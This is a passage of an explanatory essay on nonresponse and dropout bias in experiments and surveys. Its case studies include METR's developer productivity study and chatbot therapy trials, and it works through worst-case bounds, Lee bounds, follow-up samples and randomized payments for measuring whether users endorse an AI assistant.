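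Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts 60 of them to 9 hours each and the other 40 to 4 hours each, which saves 30% of the total time. If the developers withhold half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will show a saving of only 22.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the missing tasks lowered its estimates.

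Intention-to-treat analysis doesn't help with tasks that developers withheld, because METR never assigned them to either condition. The comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair, but it applies only to work that developers were willing to do without AI. Losses after assignment did damage the comparison, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR can keep unfinished tasks on its list, but they have no completion times to analyse.

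Lower pay is another possible cause. METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second, so developers had less reason to put up with slow work. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but accepts that the pay cut probably contributed. Both changed between the experiments, so comparing the experiments can't separate their effects. Randomly offering some developers the old rate would help.

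METR lists six ways forward. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or drop out. It could give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding any, but METR would learn less about the work they normally choose. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to pick out particular tasks, but METR expects that more of them would refuse to join, and the experiment would be worse at detecting an effect. The other options are observational data, better questionnaires and tests of the AI systems themselves. These don't require developers to give up AI, but they lose the benefit of random assignment.

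A company would face the same difficulty if it asked randomly chosen users to give up its assistant for a month and then compared their well-being with other users'. People who value the assistant most might refuse, making it look less useful than it is. People who use it out of a habit they can't break might also refuse, which could hide any harm it does them.

### Dropout in chatbot trials

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI therapy app, ChatGPT and no chatbot over three weeks. Participants in the two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations.

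| | AI therapy | ChatGPT | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Recorded as dropouts | 29 (66%) | 28 (47%) | 19 (44%) |
| Completed the final survey | 28 (64%) | 36 (60%) | 28 (65%) |

Only 15 people had not dropped out of AI therapy, but 28 answered the final survey, so at least 13 of the recorded dropouts answered it. They had abandoned the tool without leaving its study, a distinction Eysenbach described. Because the researchers kept surveying people who had stopped using the app, they got answers that a survey inside the app would have missed.

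Kuta and colleagues worried that the uneven dropout would bias a comparison of people who had completed the programme, so they made intention-to-treat their main analysis. In that analysis, scores on a depression scale from 0 to 27 fell by 2.7 points more with AI therapy than with no chatbot, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Among people who completed the programme, depression scores fell slightly more with ChatGPT than with AI therapy. Neither difference between the chatbots was statistically significant, but a company that picked the chatbot with the larger drop would have picked a different one in each analysis.

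The main analysis included all 147 participants, but 55 (37%) had no final score. The statistical model used their first scores and relied on the assumption that the final ones were missing at random. A test found insufficient evidence that the gaps depended on people's recorded answers (p = 0.06), which is weak reassurance in such a small trial. No test of recorded answers could show whether people had stopped responding because they felt worse after the first survey.

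People with a more positive attitude to AI at the start were also more likely to complete the final survey, which suggests selection. The odds of completion were 1.48 times as high for each step up the four-step attitude scale, which would raise a 60% chance of completion to 69%.

It is also unclear whether the researchers settled their list of participants before or after random assignment. In the abstract, they describe 185 people as randomly assigned, 147 of whom were eligible and completed the first survey, but elsewhere they describe only the 147 as randomized. If they removed the other 38 after assignment, the groups they compared were not the ones that randomization created.

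*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much more even dropout in a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students to use the app or wait for it. At the end, 74% of the students with the app and 70% of those without it completed the survey. Students earned course or research credit for each survey they completed, however much they used the app, which probably helped keep dropout even. The analysis included students regardless of how much they used Flourish, but it used only completed surveys, so it could not measure change for the 75 students who completed just one.

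Two groups with nearly equal completion rates can still be missing different kinds of people. Eric Bywaters, a rheumatologist at the 1959 Vienna conference, warned that two drugs could lose equal numbers of patients, one because its patients had recovered and the other because its patients had switched treatments.

The same can happen in a product test. Suppose two versions each have 1,000 users, 600 of whom would endorse their use, and 700 people on each version answer. On the old version, everyone is equally likely to answer, so 420 of the 700 replies are favourable, or 60%. On the new version, 80% of endorsers answer but only 55% of the others do, so 480 are favourable, or 68.6%. The company sees a gain of almost 9 points even though the same share of users would endorse each version, and it can't detect the bias by comparing response rates, because both are 70%.

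## Bounds and follow-up samples for people who never answered

Two products can produce identical survey data even if twice as many people endorse one as the other. Suppose product D has 10,000 starters, as version A does, and its users behave as follows.

| | Version A | Product D |
|---|---|---|
| Starters who would endorse | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Starters who would not | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Endorsers who stay | 5,400 | 2,700 |
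| Others who stay | 2,000 | 4,700 |
| Total who stay | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| Favourable replies | 540 | 540 |
| Other replies | 100 | 100 |
| True endorsement among starters | 60% | 30% |

A company knows how many people started, how many stayed and what the 640 respondents said, and these figures are the same for both products. The products differ only in the behavior of people whose opinions the company never learns. Version A's remaining endorsers are twice as likely to answer as its other remaining users, while product D's are about nine times as likely. If the two products' users also match in every trait the company records, any method of weighting or prediction will give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 15 points for at least one of them.

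Opinion polls have the same problem. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, points out that a poll may show 40% approval when true approval is 60%, if approvers are reluctant to answer, or 20%, if they are eager to. More generally, Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, say that each value the missing answers could produce follows from some model of nonresponse, and the data can't show which model is right. A company can therefore either report the whole range of possible values or collect new data about the people who did not answer.

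### Worst-case bounds

Horowitz and Manski find the range by filling in the missing judgments with the two extremes. If none of the 9,360 missing starters would endorse version A, true endorsement is 540 ÷ 10,000, or 5.4%. If all of them would, it is 9,900 ÷ 10,000, or 99.0%. The range is 93.6 percentage points wide because 93.6% of starters are missing.

A survey with fewer missing people gives a more useful range. Horowitz and Manski's example is a long-running US study that tried to interview 6,812 young people in 1979 and went back to them every year. In 1991, 5,556 of them reported whether they had a job, and 78.0% of those had one. The worst-case bounds on the share with a job in the whole group are about 64% and 82%. Leaving out the 701 people who never gave an interview narrows the range to between 71% and 80%, but that range describes only people who gave at least one interview.

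Horowitz and Manski also used the bounds to check the study's official weights. The weighted estimate of 79.6% could be correct only if 86.7% of the missing people had jobs. Other researchers had found that people who later dropped out of the study were less likely to have jobs than people who stayed. The weights were meant for a larger version of the sample, though researchers often applied them to this one.

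Pollsters could report this uncertainty as a single number. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a "total margin of error" that covers both chance and nonresponse:

total margin of error = ½ × √(response rate² ÷ number of replies + nonresponse rate²)

In a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, 1,532 of more than 113,000 voters answered. The newspaper reported a margin of 2.8 points, but the formula gives a total margin of about 49 points. A larger poll would barely reduce this, because only the part under the square root that depends on the number of replies would shrink, and it is already tiny.

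The formula goes with an estimate at the middle of the worst-case range, which minimizes the largest possible error. For version A, this estimate is 52.2%, with a total margin of 46.8 points. The estimates for versions B and C are also about 52%, so the company can't use them to choose among the three versions. Horowitz and Manski's *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments With Missing Covariate and Outcome Data* extended worst-case bounds to randomized experiments. In a test of version B against version A, B's effect on endorsement could be anything from −94 to +94 points.

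According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative. This is a fair complaint because few people would believe that every user who never answered loves the product, or that every one regrets it. But a company that reports a range narrower than 5.4% to 99.0% is relying on an assumption, and readers can judge the result only if the company states that assumption.

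### People who would answer under either version

The economist David Lee found a way to narrow the bounds for a randomized test by applying them to a smaller group of people. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) studies Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government had assigned applicants at random, but researchers could see wages only for those who had a job, and the programme itself affected who had one. Worst-case bounds on its effect on wages four years later ran from −75% to +80%. Lee's method gave bounds of −3.7% and +11.2%.

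The method estimates the effect on people whose outcome researchers would see in either group. In a product test, these are the people who would answer the survey whichever version they had. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls them always-responders.

Suppose the company randomly assigns 10,000 people to version A and 10,000 to version B, which drives unhappy users away. It gets 640 answers from A and 540 from B. The calculation assumes that B can stop people from answering, but that everyone who answers under B would also have answered under A. All 540 of B's respondents are then always-responders, people who would answer under either version. Because assignment was random, about 540 of A's respondents are also always-responders, and the other 100 or so would have been silent under B.

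The company can't identify those 100 people, so it removes them under the two most extreme assumptions about their answers. If all 100 gave favourable answers, 440 of the remaining 540 endorse version A, or 81.5%. If all 100 gave unfavourable answers, all 540 do. Version B's score among always-responders is 91.7%, so its effect on them lies between −8.3 points (91.7 − 100) and +10.2 points (91.7 − 81.5). The plain comparison shows a gain of 7.3 points, but the company can't rule out that B made even these people less satisfied, as it did in the worked example, by 0.9 points.

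These bounds are far narrower than ±94 points, but they describe only 5.4% of the people in the test and by definition exclude everyone whom version B drove away. If B had no effect on always-responders but made everyone else miserable, Lee's method would correctly give bounds that include zero.

The one-direction assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is also doubtful for a redesign. Version B's longer, more technical answers may drive beginners away while keeping some experts who would have found version A shallow. Suppose that 200 of B's 540 respondents would not have answered under A. Only 340 people then answer under both versions, and the company has to remove 300 of A's respondents and 200 of B's. The effect on those 340 could be from −13.2 to +29.4 points.

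Lee calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable" when researchers know only people's assignments, outcomes and whether they responded. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the assumption fails and the true effect is zero, but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. The same error can occur when two versions have equal response rates but different kinds of people answer. The company then removes nobody and reports the whole difference caused by who answered as a real gain. As a partial check for that case, Lee suggests comparing the recorded traits of respondents in the two groups.

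Researchers don't need the assumption if the two groups' response rates add up to more than 100%, because some people must then be willing to answer under both versions. In the test of A and B, the rates add up to 11.8%, so there may be nobody who would have answered under both.

### How many federal employees are dissatisfied?

The US government asks about 1.7 million of its employees each year, "Considering everything, how satisfied are you with your organization?" In 2022, about a third of them responded, and 31% of respondents did not choose "satisfied" or "very satisfied". The official weights, which adjust for traits such as agency, age, sex and supervisory status, raised this to 34%. Auerbach (2025), in *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, uses when people replied to estimate that the true figure is 20% to 22%.

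The share of each day's respondents who were dissatisfied fell from slightly under 35% when the survey opened to slightly under 27% six weeks later. Auerbach argues that dissatisfied employees answered sooner, so fewer of them were left to answer later.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 employees are dissatisfied. Each working day, 2% of the dissatisfied employees who have not yet answered do so, compared with 1% of the satisfied ones. On the first day, 4 dissatisfied and 8 satisfied people answer, so 33% of respondents are dissatisfied. At the start of the thirtieth day, about 111 dissatisfied and 598 satisfied people have not answered, and 27% of that day's respondents are dissatisfied. Over the 30 days, 30% of all respondents are dissatisfied, compared with 20% of all employees.

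Auerbach's model uses the trend to calculate how likely each group was to answer on each day, given an assumed share of dissatisfied employees. If that share is 20%, dissatisfied employees were about twice as likely to answer as satisfied ones throughout the six weeks. If it is 34%, the two groups were equally likely to answer at first, but satisfied employees were nearly twice as likely by the end. Auerbach considers the steady ratio in the first case the simpler explanation and found similar results for 2018 and 2023.

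If this is right, the official weights moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Auerbach suggests that traits such as supervisory status may partly result from satisfaction. In the paper's invented example, half of a workforce is dissatisfied. The share among respondents is 47%, but adjusting for supervisory status lowers the estimate to 35%, because dissatisfied supervisors are unusually keen to answer and dissatisfied junior staff are not.

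The argument assumes that the ratio between the groups' daily response rates is constant or changes slowly. When Auerbach let it vary freely from week to week, the model gave unrealistic results. Satisfied employees may also have put the survey off until a late reminder, which would change the ratio. Similar results from other years don't rule this out, because people could put off the survey every year. There is no independent record of employees' satisfaction to check against. Still, the study shows that two reasonable methods can produce very different estimates from the same answers, 34% and about 20%, even with more than half a million respondents.

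The method would not help much with version A, because so few people answer that the pool of endorsers hardly shrinks. If endorsers answer about twice as fast as other users until 10% of them have replied, the share of favourable answers falls only from 84.7% on the first day to 84.0% on the last, which is too small a drop to detect in 640 replies. An optimized survey would add another problem, because software that keeps changing when it prompts people also changes who answers on which day.

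### Following up a random sample

A more reliable approach is to choose some of the missing people at random and try much harder to get their answers. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for mail surveys in 1946. Interviewers would visit the people chosen, whose answers would represent everyone who had not returned the form.

Suppose the company behind version A draws 500 people at random from the 9,360 starters who gave no answer, including those who left. Of the 9,360, 5,460 would endorse the product, so if all 500 answer, about 292 of them (58.3%) should be favourable. The company then combines the two groups:

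0.064 × 84.4% + 0.936 × 58.3% = 60.0%

The margin of error is about 4 points. These 500 answers are more useful than any number of answers from extra volunteers, because they come from people the original survey missed.

But some of the 500 will refuse. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case bounds to the people who don't answer the follow-up either. The table shows the results for version A if endorsers and others are equally likely to refuse. The company doesn't know whether they are, so it has to report the whole range.

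| Share of the 500 who answer | Lowest possible endorsement | Highest possible endorsement | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 99.0% | 93.6 |
| 40% | 27.2% | 83.4% | 56.2 |
| 60% | 38.2% | 75.6% | 37.4 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 63.9% | 9.4 |
| All | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

Worst-case bounds guard against the error of assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Suppose 60% of a sample of 500 users endorse a product, but endorsers are more willing to answer, so 204 of the 300 answers are favourable. If the company treats the 200 people who refused as similar to the 300 who answered, it estimates endorsement at 68%. Counting all 200 as unfavourable, then all as favourable, gives a range of 40.8% to 80.8%, which includes the true 60%.

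Coppock and colleagues tried the method in an online experiment on how a news article about a divided electorate affected people's view of political polarization. Of 1,980 participants, 536 did not complete a later survey. On a scale from 0 to 6, worst-case bounds put the article's effect between −1.54 and 1.71 points. The researchers then chose 100 of the 536 at random and offered them $4 instead of $1, and 72 answered. This narrowed the bounds to between −0.34 and 0.57, which still included zero but ruled out a large effect.

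They also suggest a compromise between worst-case bounds and full trust in the follow-up answers. The company could assume, for example, that three quarters of the people who refuse twice resemble those who answered the follow-up, and allow the other quarter to hold any opinion. If 60% of the sample answers, this narrows the bounds from 37.4 points wide to 9.4. The company can't test the three-quarters figure, but it can show how large the share allowed to hold any opinion would have to be to overturn its conclusion.

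A follow-up also assumes that people give the answer they would have given to the original survey, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A user might be more polite on the phone than on a screen, or kinder to a company that has just paid them. Views can also change. Someone who regretted their evenings with an assistant in March may have forgotten by June, or may regret them more.

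The main practical difficulty is reaching people. Bailey doubts that researchers can get nearly everyone to answer, because even academic surveys that run for months struggle to reach a 40% response rate. At that rate, version A's range would be 56 points wide. Follow-ups are also expensive. At $50 per interview, 500 interviews cost $25,000, and repeating them for twenty candidate versions would cost $500,000. Even if everyone answered, the margin of error for comparing A and B would be nearly 6 points, and B is only 5 points worse. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 follow-ups for each version.

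Follow-ups are therefore better suited to a final decision than to every experiment. A company that optimized its follow-up score could still favour versions whose critics refuse both the survey and the follow-up, but the worst-case width limits how much it could gain. If 90% of the follow-up sample answers, selective refusal can change the estimate by at most 9.4 points, compared with 93.6 in the original survey.

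### Reaching people who have left

The 2,600 people who left version A within 90 days are the hardest to reach. A survey inside the product misses them, so the company needs a current email address or phone number and permission to use it.

Reaching them would remove much of the error. If a random sample of version A's former users all answered, the company would learn that 23.1% of them endorse their use. It could then combine this with the score from the remaining users:

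0.74 × 84.4% + 0.26 × 23.1% = 68.4%

This removes 16.0 of the 24.4 points of error. The other 8.4 points come from remaining users who ignored the survey, so the company needs to follow up with them too.

Many companies could ask more cheaply with an exit survey on the page where people cancel, but this would miss people who gradually stop using a free product and never open that page. Suppose that only 800 of version A's 2,600 former users formally cancel and that 10% of these would endorse their use. The other 1,800 then include 520 endorsers, or 28.9%. Even if everyone who cancelled answered, the company would underestimate endorsement among former users. It would overestimate endorsement if the angriest people deleted the app without cancelling.

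An exit survey also measures opinion at an unusual moment. Someone who has just decided to leave may be annoyed by a price increase but think months later that the product was worth using, or may realize only after leaving how much time it took up. Asking why people cancelled doesn't show whether they endorse the product, because someone who loved it and someone who regretted using it could both answer "too expensive".

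The company's other goals can easily distort the sample. If a more complicated cancellation page makes people give up before they reach the exit survey, the survey misses some of the most frustrated users. If the email to former users also offers a free month, people who are thinking of coming back have more reason to open it. To avoid this, the company should draw its sample from the original list of people who started using the product and keep the survey separate from any attempt to win people back.

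### Paying a random group to answer

A company can use randomized inducements to learn something about nonrespondents without reaching all of them. It offers a random half of its users a payment, an extra reminder or a shorter survey. Because the offer is random, the two halves hold the same opinions on average. If the people who answer only because of the offer have different opinions from the usual respondents, willingness to answer must be related to opinion.

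Suppose the company behind version A splits its 7,400 remaining users into two halves, each with 2,700 endorsers and 1,000 others. The payment multiplies everyone's odds of answering (the chance of answering divided by the chance of not answering) by four.

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers who answer | 270 (10.0%) | 831 (30.8%) |
| Others who answer | 50 (5.0%) | 174 (17.4%) |
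| Score | 84.4% | 82.7% |

The score falls slightly because the payment brings in relatively more non-endorsers. If the company assumes that the payment changes everyone's odds of answering by the same factor, whatever their opinion, then the only endorsement rate that fits all four counts is 73.0%, which is the true rate. The calculation doesn't cover people who have left unless the company makes them the same random offer.

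Bailey applied this approach to a 2019 survey of 3,573 American adults, but with a treatment that discouraged answers. A random half went straight to political questions, and 61% answered. The others could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22% chose politics and answered. Of all respondents, 77% said they were "absolutely certain" to vote in the next election. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75%, and Bailey's method to about 57%, which is closer to usual turnout in midterm elections.

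Among white Midwesterners, the method raised estimated approval of Donald Trump to 58%, from 43% with ordinary weights. For the country as a whole, the results showed little sign that approval affected who answered. A company that looked only at its users as a whole could miss a similar bias if critics were reluctant to answer in one group and eager in another.

The key assumption is that the inducement works equally well on people with different opinions. Bailey warns that if it attracts only supporters, the corrected estimate may be worse than an ordinary weighted one. The choice of topics in the 2019 survey may have had this problem, because people who don't care about politics are both less likely to vote and more likely to choose movies. That could have exaggerated the correction for turnout. Bailey recommends the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a final test, and advises pollsters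 to choose inducements unrelated to the survey's subject.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) checked such corrections against government records on the whole population, including people who did not take part. It linked these records to a Norwegian survey that offered random payments, and found large differences in employment and related outcomes between participants and others. The paper's own model, which lets people differ in two unrecorded ways in how they decide whether to take part, came closer to the truth than other methods. This is good evidence that random payments can help. But no government record shows whether people endorse their use of an assistant, so a company could not check its correction in the same way.

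Low response rates are another obstacle. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) surveyed researchers, and payments and two reminders raised its response rate only from 1.9% to about 4.5%. Even the much stronger payment in the example changes the score by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The company would need many more users to tell the change from chance.

An optimized incentive could also hide the nonresponse bias it is meant to reveal. Suppose the company pays in credit for its own product, which appeals more to people who like the product. If 15.4% of non-endorsers answer instead of 17.4%, the score is 84.4% in both halves. The company would conclude that nonresponse had caused no bias, but its estimate for remaining users would be 11.4 points too high. Software that maximizes replies per dollar might well select product credit, because it costs the company less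 than cash. Cash is safer, and the company should choose it before anyone sees the scores.

### An independent body with the list of starters

All these methods leave the company in charge of whom it asks and when. It could hand those decisions to an outside body, such as a university, an auditor or a statistical agency. That body would hold the list of everyone who started using the product, draw the sample, send the same invitation for every version, and publish how many people did not answer. The product team would see the results only after the survey closed.

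According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the national statistical agency ran the Norwegian survey with a random sample of all adults, assigned payments at random, and merged the answers with government records. Employers had no part in deciding which workers to ask. If an outside body ran an endorsement survey, the company could not ask users only after a success or quietly drop light users when cleaning the data.

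Using an outside body would not make silent people answer. If only 6.4% of starters reply to it, the worst-case bounds are as wide as before. People might speak more freely to a university than to the company, but they might also ignore an unfamiliar sender. There is also a privacy problem, since the company would have to share the contact details of people who never agreed to hear from anyone else.

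A company could still influence who is on the list. If it counts people as starters only when they create an account, the list that the outside body sees leaves out those who try the product once without signing up. The company could also coach users inside the product while the survey runs, as some car dealers do with their customers.

The outside body could avoid relying on the company's list by sampling the general population, as Norway's agency did, and asking people whether they had tried the product. If 2% of adults had tried it, the body would need answers from about 25,000 people to find 500 starters. Some people who tried the product briefly would have forgotten it, so the survey would again miss short-term users.

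### Counting silence as a no

The easiest alternative, which needs no new data, is to count everyone who didn't answer as a non-endorser. The company's score is then the share of starters who replied favourably. For version A this is 5.4%, the lower worst-case bound. It is hard to dispute as a minimum, because 540 of 10,000 starters did say that they endorse their use.

Under the ordinary score, a company's result rises when a critic leaves. Counting silence as a no removes that gain, and every endorser who leaves or stops answering lowers the score. To show that most starters endorse version A, the company would need favourable answers from 5,000 of its 6,000 endorsers, or about 83%, so it would have a strong reason to find people who had left happy.

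The company would also have a reason to pester users. If a more prominent prompt doubled the response rates for version B, B's score would rise from 4.95% to 9.9% and beat both A and C, even though nobody had changed their mind. The company could also make the question hard to close, repeat it until people gave in, or press those it expected to be favourable. The rule is also unfair to a product that solves a one-time problem, because satisfied people who have moved on count against it. A fixed survey procedure, with the same number of reminders for every version, prevents the simplest of these tricks.

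The rule works best with a follow-up, so that only people who stay silent twice count as a no. If 60% of version A's follow-up sample answers, the score is 38.2%, and the company can't claim a majority. If 90% answers, the score is 54.5%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The company could then say that more than half of all starters endorse their use, even if everyone it failed to reach regrets trying the product.
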